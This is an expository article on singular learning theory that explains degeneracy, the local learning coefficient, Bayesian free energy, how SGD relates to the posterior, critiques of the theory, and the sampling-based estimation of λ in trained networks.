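# Degeneracy in singular learning theory: flat directions and generalization in neural networks

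## What degeneracy is and how the learning coefficient measures it

A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit a set of examples. In most networks, many different weight settings give the same predictions, so there are usually ways to move a trained network's weights from their current values that leave the loss the same or nearly the same. A network with much of this freedom is highly degenerate.

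Singular learning theory is the branch of mathematical statistics centred on degeneracy. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it since about 2001 with students and collaborators. Its main quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly good weight settings become scarce as the maximum allowed loss is lowered. Watanabe proved that in Bayesian learning λ replaces the parameter count in the formulas for model selection and expected error. Deep learning researchers took up the theory because parameter counts explain so little about neural networks, which can predict new data well even with far more weights than training examples.

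### Regular and singular models

The training loss is the average error on the training examples, and the population loss is the expected error over the distribution they come from. λ describes the geometry of the population loss, but only the training loss is available in practice. The theory defines the error on an example as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that this covers mean squared error and cross-entropy, two of the standard losses in machine learning.

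At a minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the first information about how the loss changes nearby. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward like a parabola. In the remaining directions the loss is flat to second order, so it may stay constant or rise slowly, for example as the fourth power of the distance.

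The Fisher information matrix describes how the model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. If p(y|x,w) is the probability that the model with weights w gives to output y on input x, the entry for weights i and j is the expected product of the derivatives of log p(y|x,w) with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. If a small move in some direction leaves every prediction unchanged, the matrix is zero in that direction. Where the weights reproduce the true distribution exactly, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the population loss.

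A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite (nonzero in every direction) at every weight setting. Fitting a straight line to points is a regular problem. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues consider feedforward networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. The Fisher matrix of such a network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting.

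Each hidden ReLU unit has a symmetry that creates one flat direction, whatever the network has learned. Multiplying all the weights going into the unit by any positive number, and dividing all the weights coming out by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also preserves the function, but this change is discrete, so it creates separate copies of a solution without adding a flat direction around any of them.

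In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls such facts "boring generic symmetries". They are enough to prove that a network is singular, but they hold equally for every solution, so they can't be used to distinguish between solutions. The interesting degeneracy depends on the solution. For example, if training drives all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero, its incoming weights have no effect and can take any value. They don't have this freedom in a solution that uses the unit. Two networks with the same architecture and the same loss can differ greatly in how much of this solution-dependent degeneracy they have, and λ measures the difference.

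### Measuring by volume

Take a weight setting w* at a local minimum of the population loss, and a small ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss lies within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks to zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

with a constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m of at least 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) at w*, and m is the multiplicity. Taking in all the weights at once, instead of a ball, gives Watanabe's original global coefficient, which equals the smallest local coefficient among the best weight settings. A small λ means that low-loss weights stay plentiful as the tolerance tightens, so smaller λ is more degenerate. Lau and colleagues also put this in bits: when m is 1, halving an already small tolerance means that it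 takes λ more bits to pick out the acceptable weights.

For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to (√ε)^d, which is ε^(d/2). The steepness of the loss affects only the constant c.

In the simplest case, the loss is w₁² + w₂². The acceptable weights form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, half the number of parameters. Now let the loss be (u+v)², as when a model uses only the sum of its two parameters. The acceptable weights form a strip along the line u = −v with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, the same as for a single parameter with loss w².

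On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is below ε when |w₁|·w₂² < √ε. If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square satisfies this, which gives an area of 4ε^(1/4). The rest of the square adds slightly less than another 4ε^(1/4). The total is close to 8ε^(1/4), so λ is the exponent, 1/4.

The logarithm appears when the loss is a²b², an example from *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026). This loss is zero along both axes, and the area where it is less than ε is of order √ε · log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

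| Loss near its minimum at the origin | Volume within ε, up to a constant | λ | m | Rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| u² + v⁴ | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| (u+v)² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers follow from a general rule. If the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on, each variable with a nonzero power has a candidate value 1/(2kⱼ). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of variables that tie for it. For w₁²w₂⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Most losses are not products, but Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees a change of variables that turns them into products locally. This change can scale volume by a factor of uⱼ^(hⱼ), and the candidate then becomes (hⱼ+1)/(2kⱼ). For example,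 in polar coordinates w₁² + w₂² becomes r² and the area element contributes a factor of r, so λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, as before. Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. Researchers can compute it by hand only for small models, and for trained networks they estimate it by sampling.

### Why counting flat directions is not enough

For some losses, but not all, λ is half the number of directions that are not flat. For example, when the loss near a minimum is a sum of d′ squares and the other d − d′ directions are completely flat, λ is d′/2.

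A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ is an exception to the rule. Its curvature at the minimum is zero, so it looks the same as a flat direction in the Hessian. But the interval in which the loss stays within a tolerance ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so the direction contributes 1/4 to λ, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary direction and 0 for a flat one. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval is 0.2 long, compared with 0.02 for u².

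Even an exact count of flat directions can mislead, because points with the same count can have different learning coefficients λ. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and every point on them except the origin has exactly one flat direction. Near such a point on the axis where w₁ is zero, the loss grows as the square of the distance from the axis, so λ is 1/2. Near one on the axis where w₂ is zero, the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance, so λ is 1/4.

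One of the smallest possible networks also has this loss when the true function is zero. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks whose activation function is a power, including one with two weights that maps x to b·aʳ·xʳ. If the true function is not zero, λ is 1/2, because the rescaling symmetry removes one of the two degrees of freedom and the other contributes the full 1/2. If the true function is zero, λ falls to 1/(2r), which is 1/4 for r = 2. So λ depends on the data as well as the architecture, unlike d/2.

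For these polynomial networks, Graziani's theorems separate shared from solution-specific degeneracy exactly, except at weights where the architecture itself degenerates. Here d is the number of weights minus the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. If small weight changes can move the function in d independent ways at every weight setting that computes it, then λ is d/2, so the symmetries have only lowered the parameter count. If they can move it in only r independent ways at one of these settings, with r < d, then λ is at most (d+r)/4, which is less than d/2.

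The Hessian does give a floor. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of the population loss the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ. The proof has three steps:

1. With r now standing for the rank of the Hessian, a smooth change of coordinates splits the loss into u₁² + … + uᵣ² and a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. The remainder is never negative and has no second-order part. The change of coordinates leaves λ as it was.
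2. Deleting the remainder can only lower the loss. More weights then fall within any given tolerance, so λ can only go down or stay the same.
3. What is left is a sum of r squares, for which λ is r/2. The λ of the full loss is therefore at least r/2.

Muta and Imaizumi also derive a bound on generalization error from this inequality. The theorem requires an analytic loss, meaning that a convergent power series describes the loss around each point. ReLU networks do not meet this requirement because the ReLU has a kink at zero. In their experiments on small networks with GELU activations, which are smooth, twice the estimated λ roughly bounded the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. With ReLUs, the results did not clearly support the inequality.

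Kurumadani (2026) proves a formula in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* that limits how far λ can exceed this lower bound. It shows that λ is at most half the rank of the Fisher matrix plus a term for the weights of redundant hidden units. For example, suppose a tanh network has one input, three hidden units and one output, and the true function is zero. When all six weights are zero, the Hessian is zero, so its rank gives a lower bound of zero for λ, while d/2 is 3. Kurumadani's formula gives at most 5/6. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the output and input weights of hidden unit i, the predictions depend on the weights first through the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ, then through the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ³, and so on through higher powers, with each later sum restricting the weights less.

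### One function, several values of λ

Muta and Imaizumi give an example using reduced-rank regression, which is a linear network with a narrow middle layer. The network multiplies the input by a matrix V and the result by a matrix U. With three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, V has 6 entries and U has 20, so there are 26 weights and d/2 is 13. The true function copies the first input to the first output and sets the other nine outputs to zero. One hidden unit can do this alone, so the other is redundant.

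Near the solutions that Muta and Imaizumi compare, the loss behaves, in suitable coordinates, like twelve squares plus the product |a|²·|b|². The twelve squares come from the function itself and contribute 6 to λ at each solution. The vector b represents the redundant unit's incoming weights and has two components, one fewer than the number of inputs. The vector a represents its outgoing weights and has nine components, one fewer than the number of outputs. Each vector has one fewer component because changes in the working unit can compensate for the missing one. The redundant unit leaves the function unchanged only if a or b is zero.

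- If the incoming weights b are zero and the outgoing weights a are not, the loss rises with the square of b. Two more squares join the twelve, the Hessian has rank 14, and λ is 7.
- If the outgoing weights a are zero and the incoming weights b are not, nine squares join the twelve. The rank is 21 and λ is 10.5.
- If both are zero, the product is of fourth order and adds nothing to the Hessian, whose rank stays at 12. It still adds 1 to λ, because for a typical small a the two components of b must lie in a disc whose area is proportional to ε. So λ is 7 and 2λ is 14, two more than the rank.

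All three weight settings compute exactly the same function, with zero loss, but their coefficients range from 7 to 10.5. The coefficient λ depends on the weight setting and those near it, so knowing only the function a network computes is not enough to determine λ. The coefficients differ in this example because shutting off a spare unit on the side with ten connections restricts the weights far more than shutting it off on the side with three.

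### Older measures of flatness

The idea that flat minima generalize better is older than its use in singular learning theory. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They based their argument on description length. Weights in such a region can be specified with low precision, and therefore in few bits, and a network with a short description should overfit less.

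Degeneracy is hard to quantify. One approach, which Murfet and colleagues analyse, compares the volume V(ε) at a fixed tolerance with ε^(d/2), the volume scale of a regular model. In a regular model the tolerance cancels, leaving a measure of curvature. If only d′ of the d directions matter, a term (d−d′)/2 · log ε remains, so the result depends on the chosen tolerance and goes to minus infinity as the tolerance shrinks. Measures based on the determinant of the Hessian fail for a related reason, because a single flat direction makes the determinant zero and its logarithm undefined.

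Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more damaging objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They use the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to construct equivalent networks at arbitrarily sharp minima. For example, a network with a single ReLU unit, incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, both positive, maps a positive input x to abx. If the right answer is x, the loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². If we take the loss to be exactly (ab − 1)², the greatest curvature at a solution is 2(a² + b²). This is 4 at a = b = 1 and a little over 20,000 at a = 100, b = 0.01, although both networks compute the same function and so perform equally well on new data. Measuring the volume of the whole low-loss region does not help, because every solution lies in the same strip around the curve ab = 1, which has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues conclude that most notions of flatness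 cannot directly explain generalization.

This objection does not apply to the learning coefficient. In the one-unit network, λ is 1/2 at both solutions, because ab − 1 can serve as a coordinate near either of them and the loss is its square. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and leaves the loss unaltered. Within a small ball, such a change stretches or shrinks volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so both must shrink with the same exponent and the same power of the logarithm. In the reduced-rank example, the two weight settings compute the same function, but λ is 7 at one and 10.5 at the other, so no such change of coordinates connects them.

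λ does not include the constant c. In a small ball of fixed size, the low-loss strip around a = 100, b = 0.01 is about seventy times thinner than the one around a = b = 1 at every small tolerance, but λ is the same at both points. Only in the limit of small ε does λ alone determine which of two solutions with different λ has more low-loss volume around it. At any fixed tolerance, a solution with a larger λ and gentle curvature can have more of this volume than one with a smaller λ and steep curvature.

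## Why degenerate solutions should generalize better

The argument that degenerate solutions generalize better starts with Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings instead of choosing one. The learner multiplies the prior at each setting by the probability that setting assigns to the training data, then normalizes the result to get the posterior. To predict a new output, it averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. A region of weight space therefore affects the prediction more if it contains many settings that fit the data well, and λ describes how plentiful those settings are.

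### From volume to posterior probability

The loss is an average negative log probability, so weights with training loss Lₙ give the n training outputs a joint probability of exp(−nLₙ). We consider a small region around a solution with loss L, ignoring for now the difference between training loss and population loss.

1. If a setting's loss exceeds L by ε, its posterior weight is lower than the solution's by a factor of exp(−nε), apart from differences in the prior.
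2. When ε is well below 1/n this factor is close to 1, and when ε is 10/n it is less than 1/20,000. Nearly all of the region's weight comes from settings within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum.
3. By the volume law, those settings fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1).
4. The region's total weight is therefore about exp(−nL) times this volume. Minus the logarithm of the total is the region's free energy:

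F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

Watanabe proved this formula with the training loss at the solution in place of L. The hard part of the proof is handling the random difference between training and population loss. In the review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), Watanabe explains that this difference, suitably scaled, takes the undefined form 0/0 on the set of best weights. Hironaka's theorem supplies coordinates in which it has a definite limit. For a regular model, the second term becomes (d/2) log n, so the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

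Two regions of a network's parameter space can be compared in the same way as two models. If their losses are equal and their learning coefficients differ by 1.5, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is n^1.5, ignoring multiplicities and constants. At n = 10,000 the ratio is a million to one in favour of the more degenerate region, and each doubling of the data multiplies it by about 2.8. With enough data, a difference in loss outweighs a difference in coefficients, because its effect on the ratio is exponential in n. The overall size of a region affects only the constant.

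### The error of Bayesian predictions

The free energy also determines how well the learner predicts. A Bayesian learner assigns the next example a probability equal to the total weight after seeing it divided by the total weight before. So for every n, the expected loss on a new example equals the expected rise in free energy from n examples to n + 1. Substituting the formula for free energy gives L + λ(log(n+1) − log n), or about L + λ/n. This derivation is heuristic because the formula's remainder could also change with n, but Watanabe proved the result rigorously.

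In the realizable case, L is the loss of the true distribution, which no model can beat. The expected excess error is then λ/n, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model. The reduced-rank network with 26 weights has a smallest coefficient of 7. If its outputs carry Gaussian noise, its expected excess error with 1,000 examples is about 0.007, while a regular model with as many weights would have 0.013.

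In the realizable case, all the best weight settings reproduce the true distribution, so none of them has any excess error. The λ/n term comes from the posterior's spread over nearby settings that are slightly wrong. An ordinary direction adds 1/(2n) and a completely flat one adds nothing. The theorem therefore shows that extra weights add little error if they are degenerate, but not that, of two different functions that fit the training data, the more degenerate one is closer to the truth.

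Both formulas require independent examples from one distribution, an analytic loss and a prior that is positive at the solutions. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice in statistics, violates the last condition because it is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that under this prior λ is at least d/2, so the advantage over a regular model disappears. The free energy formula can hold without realizability, but only if the training loss satisfies a condition on its fluctuations. The excess over the true distribution is λ/n only in the realizable case. Both formulas hold in the limit of large n, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for large networks the errors at finite n may be very large.

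### Fit against degeneracy in a toy model

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues analysed a version that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Only one input is nonzero at a time. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has six two-dimensional columns, one for each input, and b holds six biases. This gives 18 parameters, so d/2 is 9.

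In the two solutions compared here, the columns point to the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon represents all six inputs. Its only flat direction is a rotation of the whole figure. The other 17 directions affect the loss, so λ is 8.5. The pentagon represents five inputs but not the sixth, whose output stays at zero because its bias is negative. Small changes to that bias or to the two entries of the unused column have no effect, and these three extra flat directions lower λ to 7. The pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon, 0.06874 compared with 0.04819.

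The leading terms of the free energy are equal when 0.02055 · n = 1.5 · log n, which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, a Gaussian centred on zero, which gives the hexagon a lower probability because its weights are larger. This moved the predicted crossover to 601. They drew samples from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes and sorted them by shape. The majority switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

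The paper's definitions are slightly inconsistent. Its probability model has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the loss values above omit it. Restoring the factor halves the gap in loss and moves the predicted crossover to about 1,010 using only the leading terms, or about 1,320 with the prior constant included. The excellent match with experiment therefore holds only if the sampler also left out the ½. The prior constant alone shifts the prediction by about a third, so λ and the loss are not enough to determine the crossover at these sample sizes.

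The most probable region need not predict best. With the same numbers, the hexagon has the lower expected error, L + λ/n, from about 73 examples onward, but the leading terms of the free energy keep the pentagon more probable until 445. The free energy adds up the losses from predicting each example from the earlier ones, so the pentagon's smaller early losses keep its total lower for some time after the hexagon begins to predict better. The formulas are rough at such small n, but Watanabe makes the general point that minimizing free energy and minimizing generalization loss can lead to different choices.

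Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting some runs near a square and others from posterior samples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, but none went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the sampled posterior had already switched to the hexagon at 1,000 examples. Barriers or distance between two regions can keep SGD from making a change that the posterior makes.

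Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two regions. Their free energy curves support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. In their model, SGD can stop at a solution that is more degenerate than the one the posterior favours but predicts worse.

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Watanabe's theorems do not cover SGD, which follows a single path through weight space. The post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares SGD with the posterior on losses with one or two weights. It attributes the differences to the noise in SGD's steps, which is proportional to the Hessian near a solution of these models. For example, suppose that the true output is pure noise around zero. If a model predicts wx, its excess loss is proportional to w², and each random batch of data can push w away from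 zero. If a model predicts w²x, its excess loss is proportional to w⁴, and the gradient on every batch contains a factor of w, so the pushes shrink to zero as w approaches zero.

The simulations are consistent with this. With a high enough learning rate, SGD escaped from a sharp minimum over a barrier to a degenerate one, as the Bayesian picture would suggest. In a valley of equally good solutions with ordinary curvature across it, the noise made SGD zigzag along the valley to its most degenerate point. When the valley was also flat to second order across its width, SGD stopped near where it first arrived, so the runs stayed spread out along the valley while the posterior concentrated on the most degenerate point. These models are tiny and linear in their inputs, but they are enough to show that SGD does not always find the most degenerate solution available.

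Noise of equal strength in every direction has a different effect. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with such noise in the limit where the gradient is much stronger than the noise. For the earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴, the valley around the axis where w₁ is zero and λ is 1/2 widens toward the origin. Larsson's heuristic calculation gives a drift in that direction for a process that starts on this axis. At the origin, the process moves onto the other axis, where λ is 1/4, and never returns.

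For a general analytic loss, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion. In this motion, the process can leave a set of solutions with the same λ and m only for a more degenerate set. No one has yet proved that noisy gradient descent converges to this motion. The result also does not cover noise proportional to the Hessian, which made SGD stick in the simulations. Finally, it concerns the degeneracy of the training loss on a fixed dataset, whereas the λ in Watanabe's formulas belongs to the population loss.

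Another approach is to change the posterior to fit SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. Under what they consider reasonable training settings, the long-run distribution of SGD near a solution is a tempered posterior with a correction for which places SGD can reach. Tempering gives the data more or less weight than in the ordinary posterior, and the correction accounts for a factor that a comparison of free energies omits.

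The optimizer also affects how degenerate the solution is. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which enlarges steps in directions where the predictions barely change. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) trained networks of various sizes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small images. The estimated λ was higher with natural gradient descent, and smoothing the Fisher matrix, which makes the method more like SGD, lowered it. They also trained a network with SGD until its estimate levelled off, then continued from the same weights with each method. The estimate often rose under natural gradient descent while it stayed level or rose more slowly under SGD. The posterior depends only on the model, the prior and the data, so it cannot explain this difference between optimizers.

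### A bound for a single trained network

Muta and Imaizumi avoid the question of how training works. Their bound applies to any learned weight setting ŵ, provided that it lies within some distance δ of a global minimum w₀ of the population loss. With high probability,

population loss at ŵ ≤ training loss at ŵ + 96 · √(2λAB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here λ is the local coefficient at w₀, and A, B and C are constants that depend on the model and w₀. A limits how fast the loss on an example can change with the weights, and B limits how large that loss can be. The bound fails with probability at most exp(−nη²/(2B²)). The margin η can be arbitrarily small, but this limit on the failure probability grows as η shrinks.

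Muta and Imaizumi prove the bound by counting the functions needed to approximate, within a given tolerance, the loss of every network near w₀. To first order, only the directions counted by the Hessian's rank change these functions, and the rest contribute the term Cδ². The count therefore grows with an exponent equal to the rank, and λ enters only at the last step, through the theorem that the rank is at most 2λ. The bound also holds with the rank in place of 2λ, and is at least as tight in that form. It does not show any benefit from the higher-order degeneracy that λ reflects and the Hessian does not.

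The bound requires the true function to be realizable and the loss to be analytic, which rules out ReLU networks. It also requires the learned weights to be close to a perfect solution already, so it assumes much of what a theory of generalization has to explain. The term Cδ² does not shrink as the data grow. Even with A and B both equal to 1, the main term for λ = 7 falls below 0.1 only at about 13 million examples. The main term shrinks as √(λ/n), much more slowly than the λ/n of Bayesian prediction. The bound does, however, link λ to generalization without requiring a posterior.

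### Does low λ explain good generalization, or presuppose it?

According to the summary of the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the theory explains why neural networks generalize. Joar Skalse had disputed this claim in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data but fail on new data. Whether a Bayesian learner favours these functions depends on its prior and on the map from weights to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, including maps that make bad functions degenerate. Skalse concludes that the theorems cannot explain why neural networks in particular generalize well. Classical learning theory already guarantees that a wide class of learners generalize well with unlimited data, so the puzzle is why neural networks generalize well from limited data.

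Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 weights. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Many of these polynomials fit a single data point at (1, 1). Skalse claims that the most degenerate of them is x⁴, although simpler functions are more plausible.

The example does not work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, then for each possible true function the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient, with no weights in common. Each error adds 1/2 to λ, whether the true coefficient is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant function 1. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the simpler function is slightly more degenerate.

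The argument holds in a smaller example. Suppose a model with one weight w computes (1 − w²)x⁴. At w = 0 it computes x⁴, and if that is the true function, the loss rises as w⁴, so λ is 1/4. At w = 1 it computes the zero function, and if that is the true function, λ is 1/2. The more complicated function is more degenerate here simply because of how the model uses its weight.

Murfet was unsure about the polynomial calculation but accepted that models of this kind exist. In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct weight setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the simplicity of a function in the abstract. Murfet thought that the theory came close to explaining how models with surplus weights can generalize at all, subject to the questions about SGD and finite data, but that existing results were far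 from explaining why neural networks generalize on natural data. Skalse agreed that the gap on natural data was the point of the criticism. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* likewise suggests comparing what people want from a theory of deep learning with what this one currently provides.

Murfet still saw progress on the second part. A trained network resembles one draw from the posterior more than an average over it, and the expected loss of one draw is about L + (λ + ν)/n. The term ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much parameter settings drawn from the posterior differ in their fit to the training examples. The question then becomes why L, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted this reduction but preferred to study the map from weights to functions directly. Skalse argued that randomly chosen weights are far more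 likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling among the weights that fit the data.

Both accounts are missing the premise that the architecture makes the functions that occur in the world degenerate. Watanabe's theorems do not imply that the right function is the degenerate one. While data are limited, a degenerate region with the wrong function can hold most of the posterior, as the pentagon does in the toy model. A preference for low λ therefore helps from the start only if the premise holds.

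One commenter under the post gave a reason to expect degenerate solutions to generalize better. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the model has four, the spare unit leaves some weights free, so λ is lower than it would be if the data required all four. Data from small networks therefore have degenerate solutions in larger ones. Skalse asked whether this argument simply assumed that the network's built-in biases match the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that smaller networks better match the processes that generate real data. This is an assumption about the world, so learning theory alone cannot prove it.

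## Measuring degeneracy in trained networks and comparing it with test performance

Researchers have tried to measure degeneracy in trained networks and compare it with test performance to find out whether real data favour degenerate solutions. Most use a sampling method that Lau and colleagues published with the definition of the local coefficient. The method randomly perturbs the trained weights and uses the average rise in loss to compute an estimate of the coefficient, λ̂.

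### How the estimator works

In the free energy formula λ is the coefficient of log n, so subtracting nLₙ from the free energy and dividing by log n would give an estimate of λ. The free energy is too hard to compute, but Watanabe found that the average of nLₙ over a flattened version of the posterior has the same leading terms and can be used instead. Lau and colleagues adapt this to a single solution.

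1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their training loss.
2. Define a distribution over weights proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours low training loss. The second is a pull back towards w*, which keeps the samples from drifting to other solutions. The inverse temperature β is 1/log n. The ordinary posterior has β = 1, and a smaller β lets the samples reach higher losses.
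3. Draw samples with SGLD. Each step moves the weights slightly towards higher probability, using a gradient computed on a small batch of data, and adds Gaussian noise. Discard the early steps.
4. Average the training loss over the samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

The volume law explains why this works. When m is 1, the amount of weight space with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampling distribution multiplies this by exp(−nβε), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying that average by nβ gives λ.

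*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that n and β affect the estimate only through their product nβ, which controls how far the samples' loss rises above that of the trained network. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. If λ̂ is 1,000, the samples' average loss is 0.22 above the trained network's, which is too large a gap to approximate the limit of small ε that defines λ. A step size that is too small keeps the samples close to w* and makes λ̂ too low, while one that is too large can make the sampler diverge. According to the same paper, the step size is likely to bias the estimate even asymptotically.

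The strength γ of the pull has a subtler effect. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the ideal estimate for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

This is close to 1/2 when μ is far above γ/(nβ), close to zero when μ is far below it, and 1/4 when the two are equal. The estimator therefore gives a soft count of the directions that affect the loss, if the samples stay near the trained model, which standard settings do not guarantee. It can count a direction as flat when the loss curves only slightly along it.

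### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks offer the best check on the estimate λ̂, because Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients in 2024. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with no activation function, so they compute only linear functions, but their weights are highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues found that λ̂ closely matched the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. It matched at exact minima of the population loss and at weights found by SGD, although they used the same data to find the SGD weights and to estimate λ there.

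No one has proved that SGLD should work this well. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) notes that the existing convergence guarantees hold only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the origin. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this condition when N is more than 1. The paper compares five samplers on deep linear networks with known coefficients. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients.

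Estimates for other models match theory less closely. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, for which the theoretical λ is 100r − r²/2. A curve fitted to the estimates of λ had the same shape, but its coefficients were 13–14% too small. For polynomials of degree up to 1,000, each fitted to 500 points, the estimates fell below the theoretical value of about half the degree.

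Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, so Lakkapragada's suggested explanation, that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, cannot be right. They can be nearly equal on the interval, though. For example, x⁴⁰⁰ and x⁴⁰² differ by less than 0.002 everywhere between −1 and 1. The estimator does not count the directions that separate such polynomials because the loss changes too little along them. Above degree 499, the 500 points do not determine a unique polynomial.

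Perfect sampling would not remove this kind of discrepancy. For the loss u²v², *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) notes that the ideal value at a finite temperature is already below the theoretical 1/2. Sampler settings that work on one network can also fail on another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings tuned on one network gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 on another. For a single inactive unit, the estimates were negative, although λ cannot be negative.

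### Test accuracy in image classifiers

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They varied SGD's learning rate, batch size and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) one at a time. Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so comparing training losses would not have shown which networks were better. Penalizing large weights also lowered λ̂.

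Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, and the estimate λ̂ depends on the sampler's settings, so a single value means little. Lau and colleagues therefore compare only networks that share everything except the training setting under study.

Even so, the experiment does not show that degeneracy caused the better accuracy. Each training setting changes many properties of the solution, any of which could affect accuracy. Curvature is an obvious candidate. SGD with a high learning rate has trouble settling where the loss curves steeply, and according to Ji and colleagues' formula, gentler curvature lowers λ̂ even if λ stays the same. To separate degeneracy from curvature, researchers could test whether λ̂ predicts accuracy better than curvature does across many networks.

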